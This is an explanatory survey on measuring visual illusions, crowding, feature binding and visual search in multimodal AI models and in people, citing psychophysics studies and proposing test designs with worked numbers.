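Models can have large biases of this kind too. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed models two plain circles, one above the other, and asked which was larger. The lower circle had to be 5.7% wider before Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, chose it half the time. When the circles were equal, the model chose the lower one on about 12.5% of trials. If the image had contained inducers, a tester with only these results could have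 mistaken the bias for a 5.7% illusion.

Averaging results from both arrangements of the targets cancels any preference for one position. In the invented example, suppose the PSE is 118 pixels with the finned line on top and 106 with it below. The average is 112, so the illusion is 12 pixels, and the preference for the top is half the difference, or 6 pixels. The control without fins should have an average PSE of 100. If its average is 103, the fins account for only 9 of the 12 pixels.

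*The length of a piece of string* describes another check, in which the tester asks "which is smaller?" as well as "which is larger?" If the finned line really looks longer to an observer, their answers to both questions will be consistent, and the curves will coincide once the tester plots them on the same scale. An observer who picks the finned line whenever the choice is difficult will pick it for both questions, which moves the curves in opposite directions.

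A model that follows a learned rule about fins without comparing the lines could pass these checks, but its curve would never reach 50%, however long the plain line became. The tester should then report that the model has no PSE instead of forcing a fit.

### Repeated answers from a model

People's answers to the same image vary partly because their nervous systems are noisy. Kumaran and colleagues note that a deterministic model computes the same scores for the possible answers each time it gets the same image and question. Any variation in its answers comes from how the software picks one from those scores. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is.

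This matters for the JND. Suppose the difference between the two answers' scores is k(x − PSE), so that it grows in proportion to the distance from the PSE. At temperature T, the probability of choosing the plain line is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(x − PSE)/T]).

The JND is therefore 1.10 × T/k. Halving the temperature halves the JND without changing the PSE or how the model processes the image. A JND calculated from repeated answers to one drawing depends partly on the temperature setting, so it is not comparable with a person's.

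New drawings give more useful variation. Kumaran and colleagues made many images with the same difference between the targets but small random changes in irrelevant features, such as shifts of up to six pixels in the circles' positions. They read the scores of the answer tokens directly, so they didn't need to sample the same answer many times. At temperature 1, if two answers' scores differ by 1, the model has a 73% chance of giving the higher-scoring one.

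Token scores aren't always available, and they are harder to use with a model that reasons before it answers. Once the model has settled on an answer in its reasoning, the scores become extreme and no longer show how close the decision was. For Google's Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and then asked for an answer.

Sampled answers may also vary very little. Zheng and colleagues told models to choose at random between equivalent options, then scored how much the answers varied, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread). At temperature 1, with images and English instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.068 and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.682. In a size test, a model whose answers vary as little as Sonnet's could jump from 0% to 100% between neighbouring sizes. The PSE then lies between those sizes, but the JND is too small to estimate without finer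 steps.

### Steps too small to survive

Finer steps help only if the differences remain in the image the model receives. On a 100-pixel line, a 1% difference is one pixel. If the service shrinks the image by a quarter, the difference becomes three-quarters of a pixel, which can appear only as a slightly different shade at the end of the line. On a 600-pixel line, the same 1% is six pixels before shrinking and 4.5 afterwards. Drawing programs can also round two slightly different lengths to the same whole number of pixels. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this rounding by drawing shapes at four times the final resolution and then reducing them.

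Small targets cause problems even without shrinking. *Do You See Me* (2025) tested whether a model could detect that one of two squares was slightly rotated, and assumed that the model's encoder used 14-pixel patches. When the squares were up to 28 pixels wide, the model never detected a 1° rotation. At 14 pixels, it missed every rotation up to 3° and detected 67% of 4° rotations. A tester who finds a large JND should therefore repeat the test with larger targets before concluding that the model is imprecise in general.

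### How many calls a measurement needs

Suppose a tester uses plain lines from 70 to 130 pixels in steps of three, with 40 different drawings of each of the 21 lengths. The test then takes 840 calls. The 95% margin of error on the PSE would be roughly ±0.9 pixels for observer A in the example and about ±1.6 for observer B. To get the same margin for B as for A, the tester would need about three times as many calls, because the number required grows in proportion to the JND. Measuring outward fins, inward fins and no fins takes 2,520 calls, and asking both "which is longer?" and "which is shorter?" doubles this.

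A quick run with widely spaced lengths can show roughly where the answers change, and most later images can then use lengths near that point. Kumaran and colleagues concentrated their images this way but still used more than 10,000 for some tasks and 63,500 for others.

Testing several wordings of a question can reveal that a threshold depends on the wording, but it multiplies the number of calls to the model. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much contrast a pattern needs before a model reports seeing it. They used 160 contrast levels, 25 wordings and 10 images for each combination, or 40,000 calls for each level of detail in the pattern. The thresholds changed when the researchers replaced words such as "pattern" with synonyms, particularly for the InternVL2.5 models.

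Part of this instability may come from the yes-or-no question, "Is there a pattern in the image?" A model that readily says "yes" gets a low threshold even if it detects patterns no better than a model that says "yes" less often. The curve that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted has no lapse term and must start at 0%, so it can't represent a model that reports patterns in blank images. Asking which of two images contains the pattern would make the threshold depend less on how readily a model says "yes".

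### Curves for people and machines

Kumaran and colleagues' contrast task used two patches side by side, with a baseline contrast of 0.28. The table gives the extra contrast that the right-hand patch needed for the model to choose it half the time, and the just-noticeable difference (JND) calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | PSE | JND |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.019 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.010 | 0.050 |
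| Gemma 4 12B | −0.043 | 0.019 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +0.014 | 0.009 |

Gemma 4 could detect smaller differences than Gemma 3 but had a much stronger bias towards one side, so a more precise model is not necessarily less biased. On the circle-size task, Gemma 4's bias was so strong that its accuracy was close to chance, and the researchers excluded the result.

In another task, a square gradually turned into a circle. Qwen began to classify the shape as round 73% of the way to a circle, and Gemma 3 did so at 38%. There is no correct boundary, so the models categorised the shapes differently without either being wrong.

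*Shape vs. Context* (Haraguchi, 2026) compared how models and people read the Japanese characters ソ ("so") and ン ("n"), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. A neural network blended one into the other in 15 steps, for ten fonts. Thirty people judged each image once, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it ten times each. At the blend where people were evenly split, Gemini chose ン in about 40% of calls and GPT never did.

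The ends of the curves differed even more. Nearly all the people recognised the final image as ン, but Gemini's curve levelled off lower, and GPT's answers moved back towards ソ. Gemini's curve would need a separate lapse rate for each end. GPT's curve rises and then falls, so no S-shaped function can describe it. Any PSE from fitting one would be meaningless. Plotting the raw shares before fitting a curve would reveal this.

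GPT's bias toward ソ also depended on context. When Haraguchi placed the evenly balanced character in words that normally contain ン, such as the word for "wine", GPT mostly read it as ン. A boundary measured with isolated shapes may therefore not apply to the same shapes in a document.

The duck-rabbit study in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pictures generated from mixtures of the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit". Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the animals. The study also tested eight image classifiers, which assign fixed labels to images and can't answer questions. The researchers used each classifier's probabilities to simulate random choices by 19 participants, then fitted the same kind of logistic curve, with a lapse term, to the human and simulated choices.

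People's point of subjective equality (PSE) was 47–49% rabbit, depending on a setting of the image generator. The classifiers' PSE was 36–46%, so they switched to "rabbit" earlier. A 50% mixture is the midpoint between two descriptions in the generator's numerical code, not a physical midpoint between the animals, so the gap between people and classifiers is more informative than either one's distance from 50%.

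The classifiers' curves were also generally steeper, but this result is less reliable. Most of the slopes Hu and colleagues report lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals, which suggests an error in the analysis or the reporting.

### How strongly illusions affect people

Mazuz, Kessler and Ganel (2023), in *The BTPI*, measured three size illusions online. Participants judged 12 comparison sizes 12 times each, or 144 trials per illusion, and repeated the test the next day. The table shows the results for the 143 people in the first experiment, excluding, for each illusion, those whose answers fitted the curve poorly.

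| Illusion | Mean strength | Standard deviation between people | Mean JND | Correlation between days (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzo, on a background with strong depth cues | 44.8% | 21.0 points | 10.7% | 0.80 |
| Ebbinghaus | 44.3% | 13.3 points | 7.5% | 0.85 |
| Height–width (the taller of two equally wide rectangles looks narrower) | 2.9% | 3.5 points | 4.0% | 0.70 |

People differed widely, and the differences lasted from one day to the next. People with larger JNDs tended to experience stronger Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions (correlations of 0.37 and 0.43). Lapses were rare enough that a curve without a lapse term was preferable in five of six comparisons across two experiments.

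These comparison sizes are unsuitable for testing a model because the comparison target was always physically larger than the fixed one, by 5–82% in the Ponzo test and 10–65% in the Ebbinghaus test. An observer who saw no illusion would choose it every time, so the test would yield no PSE. The mean human PSEs were close to the middle of each range, so the narrow choice of sizes may have influenced them. Mazuz and colleagues acknowledge that participants may try to balance their answers, but they had also chosen the ranges from pilot tests, which could explain the match. A model that receives every image in a new conversation can't balance its answers in this way.

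Illusion strength also depends on the drawing. *Perceptual similarity and the neural correlates of geometrical illusions* reports logarithmic strengths of 0.41 for Müller-Lyer, 0.32 for both Ebbinghaus and vertical-horizontal, and 0.15 for Ponzo. The Ponzo illusion was about half as strong as the Ebbinghaus in that study, but Mazuz and colleagues found the two equally strong. A model's PSE is therefore best compared with that of people who saw the same images.

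It's also better to compare results one illusion at a time. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) had 30 people adjust targets with a mouse until they looked equal. Most of the 13 illusions gave repeatable results, but someone who was highly susceptible to one was usually not especially susceptible to others. The main exceptions were variants of the same illusion. Averaging many illusions would hide any such differences in a model too.

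*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) measured people and multimodal models on the same scale. The image has a short slanted line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. The line points at the top dot, but people usually choose one lower down. The score is how many dots an answer is off by, averaged over two questions, one with the dots counted from the top and the other from the bottom. The 131 people averaged 4.15, and the five models ranged from 4.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B to 7.78 for GPT-5.5 Instant.

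These averages don't show that the models have a stronger illusion. Because the correct dot is at the end of the column, every error counts in the same direction, and choosing dots at random would score 5 on average. Three of the five models scored within 0.2 of that. Their answers varied too little for random guessing, but a habit of naming a middle dot would produce much the same score. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were well past the middle, so this habit can't explain its result. Watanabe and colleagues recommend placing the correct dot in the middle in future tests. Varying the angle of the line would also let researchers fit a curve.

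The variation in the scores is even harder to compare, because the standard deviation for people (2.28) measures differences between 131 individuals, while the one for Qwen2.5-VL-32B (0.63) measures differences between one model's repeated answers. A fair comparison would need repeated answers from each person, so that variation within people could be separated from variation between them.

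## Testing whether nearby clutter hides an object from a model

Crowding, in which nearby objects make a visible target impossible to identify, is a different kind of failure from an illusion. It is a useful test for AI models partly because recall helps little. A model can't have read whether the middle letter of a newly drawn group is a K or an R.

### Crowding in people

A person looking at a cross on a screen can usually name a single letter, such as an A, some way off to the side. The A becomes hard to name when other letters closely surround it. Some people then see an A but place it elsewhere in the string, as Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari describe in *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* (2019). Others see no A at all, or see strange shapes made from parts of several letters. The viewer still detects that something is there. Blur can't explain the difficulty, because the person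 could read the A in the same place when it was alone.

If the interfering letters, or flankers, move away from the target, recognition returns at a distance called the critical spacing. Bouma's rule, which takes its name from the vision researcher Herman Bouma, relates this distance to eccentricity, the angle between the target and the point of gaze:

critical spacing ≈ 0.5 × eccentricity

A letter 10 degrees from the point of gaze therefore needs about 5 degrees of clear space between it and the nearest flankers. On a screen 57 centimetres from the eyes, one degree covers about one centimetre, so a letter 10 centimetres from the point of gaze needs about 5 centimetres of space, and a letter 2 centimetres away needs about 1. Leaning closer doesn't help a person who keeps looking at the same point, because the angle from the point of gaze to the letter and the angle from the letter to the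 flankers grow in proportion. The rule is approximate, since Rosenholtz and colleagues put the factor at 0.4 to 0.5.

In *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019) list earlier findings on how other properties of the display affect crowding. Black letters crowd a black target strongly, while white letters or filled black circles crowd it much less. The size of the letters makes little difference. Flankers on the line between the target and the point of gaze interfere more than flankers at right angles to it.

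Clark (2026) describes mounting evidence that crowding also occurs at the centre of gaze, where researchers long doubted that it mattered. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) proposes that crowding is usually peripheral because the brain receives less information from the edge of vision and makes less use of feedback there to check its first interpretation. If so, crowding should also appear at the centre when an image is shown very briefly and a second image interrupts its processing. On this account, a model could show something like crowding even without a centre of gaze.

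### Why more clutter can help

For decades, the leading explanation of crowding was pooling, the idea that later stages of the visual system combine signals from a region of the image. If the region contains both the target and flankers, their features mix. This explains the jumbled shapes and the effect of distance. It also implies that additional flankers should make the target harder to identify or, if they lie outside the region, make no difference.

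An experiment with a vernier target contradicts this. A vernier consists of two vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar slightly to the left or right. The observer reports the direction of the offset. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Bouma's window*, describe what happens when squares surround it:

- With no flankers, people can report a very small offset.
- With one square around the vernier, they need a much larger offset.
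- As further squares join the first in a row, the offset they need shrinks again.

This recovery is called uncrowding. The full row spans 17 degrees, while people can detect an offset of less than 200 arcseconds (about 0.06 degrees) in an isolated vernier. Squares as far as 8.5 degrees away therefore affect how well people judge a tiny detail. Replacing some of the squares with stars brings the crowding back, so the benefit depends on the pattern of shapes and not just their number.

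A model that pools only near the target can't use the distant squares. Enlarging its pooling region brings the squares in, but they add more irrelevant lines to the mixture. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues tested a range of models on up to 40 displays. Nearly all produced crowding, but only one, LAMINART, consistently produced uncrowding. It links aligned edges into groups and then separates the groups, so a long row of squares is easier to separate from the vernier than a single square.

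Pooling may still be part of the explanation. Rosenholtz, who worked on both papers, and her colleagues argue that a model can pool around a thousand kinds of image feature and so keep much more information than one that takes simple averages. Such a model can reproduce the error of reporting a flanker in place of the target. The version that Doerig, Bornet and colleagues tested did not produce uncrowding, but the row of squares might instead help by showing the observer exactly where to look for the vernier.

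It is also unsettled whether grouping controls crowding. Long lines beside a vernier interfere less than short ones, and gaps in the long lines bring the interference back. Moore and Zheng (2024) added notched discs to make the gaps look like bars in front of unbroken lines, but performance didn't improve. Schwetlick, Manassi and colleagues (2025), in *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*, replied that the discs had not made the lines look unbroken. They asked 15 people, who kept their eyes on a central point, to rate the display from 1 (one continuous set of lines) to 5 (three separate sets). The average was about 4. But the same person's ratings of the same display differed by 1.94 points on average, so this is an inconsistent measure of grouping. Schwetlick and colleagues also call the grouping hypothesis almost tautological unless researchers measure perceived grouping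 separately from crowding.

### Earlier experiments on neural networks

A form of crowding is easy to produce in a neural network. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained small convolutional networks, which process images through layers of local filters, to recognise isolated handwritten digits, and then added flankers. Accuracy fell as the flankers became closer or more numerous, and networks that pooled in early layers did worse.

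The effect of similarity was only partly human-like. Letters in assorted typefaces interfered more than handwritten digits did, although they look less like the targets. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the number of white pixels, which made up about 40% of the letter images and 20% of the digit images. Training with flankers helped at the trained distance of 120 pixels, but at 240 pixels accuracy fell below that for isolated digits.

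Low resolution may have contributed to all these results. The standard networks received each 1,920-pixel-wide image shrunk to a width of 60 pixels, which reduced a 120-pixel digit to less than four pixels. At that size, interference is hard to distinguish from loss of detail.

Lonnqvist and colleagues used three larger networks and a method closer to human experiments. The networks learned eight letters, always shown 56 pixels to the left of the image's centre, and then had to recognise them between flankers 25 to 45 pixels away. Accuracy rose only slightly as the distance between letter and flankers increased. The flankers' colour had no clear effect, and flankers along one diagonal interfered most. S and H, two letters the networks had not learned, caused erratic drops in accuracy as flankers.

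The mild effect of distance is weak evidence of a difference from people. If the centre of the image stands for the point of gaze, Bouma's rule puts the critical spacing at 28 pixels. Only two of the eleven distances were shorter than that, so people might also have shown little change across the other nine. The diagonal pattern and the trouble with unfamiliar letters are harder to reconcile with human crowding.

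Uncrowding was a much harder test. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues trained small read-out networks to recover the direction of isolated verniers from the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For most of the convolutional layers, the read-out networks were correct every time. Adding one square reduced accuracy sharply, and accuracy with seven squares was never higher than with one. The researchers suggested that AlexNet failed because it is feedforward, meaning that information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Once a late layer has detected a row of squares, it can't send that information back to help an earlier layer process the vernier.

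Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020), in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, tested a network that does make repeated passes. Each capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents a kind of shape. Over several rounds, the network strengthens whichever interpretation of the larger scene best fits the smaller shapes it has found. The researchers trained ten networks on verniers and on groups of identical shapes, but never on both together. When they put the verniers inside the shapes, the networks showed both crowding and uncrowding.

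Uncrowding disappeared when an ordinary feedforward layer replaced the capsules. It also did not appear with two common kinds of feedback connection, so repeated processing alone was not enough to produce it. The researchers acknowledge that the training gave the capsule networks some help by teaching them that identical shapes belong together.

The same study measured how viewing time affects people's performance. Observers saw a vernier for 20 to 640 milliseconds, either between two lines or between two drawings of boxes whose inner edges matched those lines. The boxes interfered at durations up to about 100 milliseconds, and then performance gradually improved. Extra time helped far less with the lines. Capsule networks showed a similar contrast as the number of rounds rose from one to eight. These results fit the idea that people separate the boxes from the vernier through a slow process,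 probably involving feedback.

### A feedforward network that shows uncrowding

*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) weakens the claim that feedback is necessary. The paper is mainly about how networks detect curves made of separate fragments, but it also includes a test of uncrowding in VGG19, a standard feedforward classifier. The researchers trained VGG19 on images with the vernier and the squares side by side, then tested it with the vernier inside the squares.

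When training changed only the final read-out, accuracy fell to chance with any number of squares. When training could adjust the whole network, some copies did well on the isolated vernier, worse with one square, and steadily better with more squares. A feedforward network of ordinary size can therefore produce uncrowding. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues had accepted that this was mathematically possible but expected such networks to be extremely large.

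However, the result was not reliable. In a set of eight training runs, typically one failed to learn the task, and only about two of the other seven showed the clear human pattern. Doshi and colleagues plotted the clearest one. Their result shows that a feedforward network can produce the human pattern, though it usually does not, and it leaves the human timing data unexplained. Two copies of a model with the same design and training data can give different answers, so a result from one copy may not hold for another.

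Doshi and colleagues also found that AlexNet could not learn to judge crowded verniers even when they trained it on those images. They suspect the cause is its first layer, which samples the image in large steps. This coarse sampling may also have contributed to AlexNet's failure in the 2019 study, although the read-outs there recovered some of the crowded offsets.

Many multimodal models use transformers as image encoders, which let distant patches exchange information within a single layer. So the argument that information from distant squares can't reach the vernier doesn't apply to these encoders. It is unknown whether they would use that information to group the squares.

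### The nearest evidence from multimodal models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of crowding or uncrowding in current multimodal models. Several studies have varied the space between objects or the features they share, but mostly in models that newer ones have replaced. These studies are most useful for showing which kinds of failure a crowding test has to tell apart.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, built BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks with lines, shapes and letters. Four leading models averaged 58.07%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test any. In one task, a red oval surrounded one letter of a string, and the model had to name the letter. The researchers then added spaces between the letters of the string:

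| Model | No added space | One space | Two spaces | Three spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72% | 86% | 86% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

More space helped every model, and wrong answers often named a letter next to the right one, both of which resemble crowding. But the models could spell out the whole string with the oval in place, which a person with a crowded view of it could not do. The models had identified the letters and failed to work out which one the oval surrounded.

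A few errors were closer to the jumbled shapes that people report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made 40 mistakes with three spaces. In 13 of them, it merged the oval with the letter, for example by reading a circled "a" as "@". In another 12 it named a neighbouring letter, and in the other 15 it confused "q" with "g", which has little to do with spacing.

Other BlindTest results show that errors can resemble crowding but have a different cause. When two circles were separated by a gap of 5% of their diameter, GPT-4o judged correctly whether they overlapped or touched only 18% of the time, compared with 96% for a gap of half a diameter. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o must have strongly tended to answer "yes" when the circles were close. In the counting task, separating overlapping pentagons raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 2% to 93%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro counted circles correctly only 51%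 of the time even when they were fully apart. When Gemini miscounted six or more circles in the original images, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, probably because the arrangement resembled the Olympic logo, and adding space would not correct an error that comes from memory.

Linear probes suggest that the encoder did not always cause the errors. In two small open models, probes on the encoder's output reached at least 99.47% accuracy on the two-circle and line-crossing questions. The language model also affected performance on the circled-letter task. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision used the same type of encoder, but the one with the larger language model did far better.

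### When features attach to the wrong object

A model may detect every colour and shape in an image and still combine them wrongly. In a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, it may report a yellow X. Psychologists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping each object's features together. People also make these errors when they have to answer quickly, but they can avoid them by attending to one object at a time.

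Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes. The models made more errors when a scene contained more sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different feature. Such sets can lead a model to mix up the features of different objects. The models also counted objects more accurately when every object had its own colour and shape.

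A tester could easily mistake a binding error for crowding, which in people also increases with the similarity between target and flankers. But human crowding stops when the flankers are beyond the critical spacing, while a binding error can combine features from opposite sides of the image.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined attention inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. While searching for a target, the model gave more attention to objects that shared a feature with the target than to other objects. The researchers then trained one version to write down the coordinates, colour and shape of every object before answering, and another to answer immediately. Both learned to count 5–10 objects. With 11–15 objects, the first version still did well, while the second fell to 0% accuracy for the larger counts. Handling objects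 one by one apparently reduced interference between them. Both versions struggled to count objects in photographs.

*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that extra objects lowered accuracy most when their meaning conflicted with the target's, and little or not at all when it was consistent. Plain letters and shapes are therefore safer flankers than pictures of familiar things.

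Overlap differs from crowding because it partly covers the target, which flankers leave fully exposed. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) split eight-letter words into halves such as "hard" and "ware" and printed one half in red on top of the other in green. GPT-5, the best model, read 20% of the 100 words, while ten people read all of them. The prompts may have contributed to the errors, since they asked for the word without any thinking, and the more detailed of the two described the halves as "diagonally fused together", which doesn't fit two words printed on top of each other. A follow-up could ask for the red letters only, with and without the green ones, to test whether the overlap or the instruction caused the errors.

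### Designing a crowding test

A direct test can begin by showing the model a row of three letters and asking it to name the middle one. The canvas might measure 1,120 × 896 pixels, which divides exactly into both Claude's 28-pixel patches and the 32-pixel patches of many OpenAI models. The letters are about 20 pixels wide. They are random consonants because the models tested in BlindTest did better on real words than on random strings. Colouring or circling the middle letter would be a poor choice, since colour reduces crowding in people and a circle adds clutter.

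**Isolated target.** Every letter should also appear alone, at the same size and in the same place. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave four chat models eye charts with 61 copies of the letter E, in rows that became smaller and denser. On a chart where every E pointed up, Claude in its fast mode got none right and mostly answered "down", though it got all of them right when they pointed down. Without isolated letters for comparison, a tester who used only upward Es in dense rows might have blamed the clutter for errors that came from the model's bias towards one answer.

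Shrinking an image lowers its resolution and can erase the gaps between letters, just as it can erase small details in measurements of illusion strength. If a model can't reliably read a letter on its own, the letters have to be larger before the test can measure crowding. Repeating part of the test at twice the size helps show whether the original size was too small.

**Spacing.** The centres of the letters could be 28, 42, 56, 84, 112 or 168 pixels apart. These distances equal 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 of Claude's patches, but about 0.9 to 5.3 of the larger patches. Reporting both units lets the tester see whether two models' accuracy recovers at the same distance in pixels or at the same number of patches.

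Moving the entire display by part of a patch changes which letters share a patch but not the distance between them. For example, two 12-pixel-wide letters with centres 14 pixels apart might cover pixels 1–13 and 15–27, both within the first 28-pixel patch. After a 14-pixel shift, they cover pixels 15–27 and 29–41 and lie in different patches. A large change in accuracy would suggest that the grid affects recognition. Shifts can also split a letter between patches, so isolated letters need to be tested with the same shifts. For a closed model, several small shifts are better than one because the encoder may use a finer grid than the published patch size.

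The tester should vary the flankers' similarity to the target separately from their number. They can compare letters of the same colour as the target, letters of the opposite contrast (white instead of black on a grey background) and filled discs, then add a second and third flanker on each side. None of the flankers should cover the target.

Bouma's rule makes no direct prediction for a model, because a model has no fixation point and therefore no eccentricity. The tester can still place the object and its surrounding clutter at the centre of the image and at several distances from it. If an encoder treats all patches alike, there is no reason to expect the critical spacing to grow towards the edges, so such growth would be worth investigating.

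With six distances, three kinds of flanker, four shifts and 40 drawings of each combination, the letter test takes 6 × 3 × 4 × 40 = 2,880 calls, plus 160 for the isolated letters. Each combination of distance and flanker has 160 drawings, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

People should see the same images under two conditions. In one, they look at a fixed point and the letters flash up to the side, too briefly for an eye movement. In the other, they look wherever they like, with no time limit. The first condition measures human crowding with these drawings. The second is the fairer standard for a model's overall accuracy, because a model has no time limit either. A model that can crop and enlarge the image should be tested with and without that tool.

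### Adding a test of uncrowding

For uncrowding, the target is a vernier with bars 40 pixels long, and each square is 84 pixels wide. Squares 112 pixels apart from centre to centre fit seven in a row across 756 pixels. The tester first finds an offset that the model judges correctly about 95% of the time without flankers, and then uses it in these displays:

- The vernier inside one square, or inside the middle square of a row of three, five or seven.
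- The vernier inside a row of seven alternating squares and stars, which should not help people.
- The vernier beside a single square. If this lowers accuracy as much as putting the vernier inside, the extra shape is a distraction wherever it appears.
- The vernier inside one square, with small marks at the edge of the image that show its position. If the marks help as much as the extra squares, the squares may only have shown the model where to look.

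Half of the verniers should be offset to the left and half to the right. A model may have learned from its training data that a row of squares reduces crowding, but it can't use this to work out which way a particular vernier is offset.

### Telling the possible causes apart

The table gives the results that would point to each explanation.

| Change to the display | Human-like crowding | Patch artefact | Binding failure | Too little resolution |
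|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the flankers | Target becomes readable | Target becomes readable | Target becomes readable | Target stays unreadable |
| Move the flankers away | Accuracy recovers at a critical spacing | Accuracy recovers once the letters no longer share patches | Errors continue at wide spacings | Little change |
| Shift the whole display by half a patch | Little change | Large change | Little change | Small changes possible |
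| Give the flankers the opposite contrast | Accuracy improves | Little change | Accuracy may improve | Little change |
| Ask for all the letters and their colours | Letters wrong or jumbled | Letters that share a patch wrong | Letters and colours right, but wrongly paired | Letters wrong |
| Extend one square to a row of seven | Accuracy improves | No consistent improvement | No improvement expected | No improvement |

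For the fifth row, the tester needs a version in which each letter has its own colour. Naming a flanker instead of the target doesn't distinguish crowding from a binding problem, because people with a crowded view and models with a binding problem both do it. The full list of letters is more informative. If a model lists K, R and T in the right order but says the middle letter is T, it has read the letters but failed to select the one in the question, as in BlindTest's circled-letter task.

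A tester would need several of these results together to argue that a model shows human-like crowding. Recovery with distance is the weakest evidence, since the small networks of 2017 showed it too. An improvement with seven squares that disappears when stars replace some of them would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the results would show only that the model's errors resemble a person's, without establishing whether feedback or another mechanism produced them.

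A current model may well show no crowding of letters at ordinary sizes, because models from 2024 could already read closely spaced strings. In that respect, it would resemble a person looking straight at the letters. The model is more likely to have trouble with the vernier, because it has to locate two edges precisely among nearby lines, much as it does when reading a pointer against the marks on a dial.

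## Adding tests of visual search, grouping and clinical vision

A model that struggles to locate two edges may also struggle to compare two plain lines, as GPT-5 often did in VI-Probe's controls. Errors on illusions may then be only one sign of a general weakness in basic vision. Vision scientists have other tests that can show how broad that weakness is.

### Pop-out and effortful search

A person looking for a red T among black Ts finds it almost at once, whether the display has 4 letters or 32. Psychologists call this pop-out. If the other letters are red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and each extra letter makes the search longer. This is a conjunction search. A straight line describes both cases:

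response time = a + b × N

N is the number of items, a is the time needed for everything except searching, such as pressing a key, and b is the search slope. In pop-out, b is close to zero. Someone who checks the items one by one and stops at the target checks about half of them when the target is present and all of them when it is absent. The slope should therefore be about twice as steep for displays without a target.

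A model's reply time depends on the service's hardware and traffic, so researchers have measured either accuracy or the amount of reasoning instead.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models could name the quarter of an image that contained a target. Guessing would score 25%. For comparison, they also tested 90 people, limiting how long each display was visible. When the target was a clearly larger circle, GPT-4o chose the correct quarter 83% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed as the number of other circles rose from 0 to 49. If searching had caused the errors, extra circles should have produced more of them, so the errors more likely came from naming the wrong quarter. When the target was only slightly larger than the rest, GPT-4o's accuracy was 43% and fell as more circles were added.

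The models also searched for a 2 among up to 99 rotated 5s, or the reverse. GPT-4o scored 85% when the target had its own colour, again regardless of the number of digits. When it had to find the target by shape, or by shape and colour together, its accuracy fell as the number of digits grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% and Llama 3.2 90B scored 55% with a uniquely coloured target, so pop-out was much less clear in these models.

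A third task used shaded discs that look like balls lit from one side. People easily notice a ball lit from below, probably because light usually comes from above. GPT-4o located the odd ball 73% of the time when it was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above. People showed a similar preference, but GPT-4o's accuracy was too low to count as pop-out.

### When a model stops searching

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave 1,250 people and three of Google's lighter models the same kind of search. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, and Gemma 3 27B. The task was to determine whether a display of 4 to 256 objects contained a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a plain yellow cube. Half of the 6,300 images contained the target.

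The models made errors on fewer than 5% of images when the target had a unique colour, however many objects there were. In the harder conjunction searches, their error rate reached 40–50% on images with many objects, close to the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

Separating the images with and without a target shows that the models often had a default answer. When the other objects were yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed at most 9% of targets, but with 256 objects they also reported a target in more than half of the displays that had none. In the most complex three-dimensional scenes, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that was absent. People took longer over most displays without a target and answered them more accurately.

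The same types of display still tended to be difficult for both people and models. Across 18 types, the rank correlation between their error rates was 0.82. The correlation does not show that they made errors on the same images.

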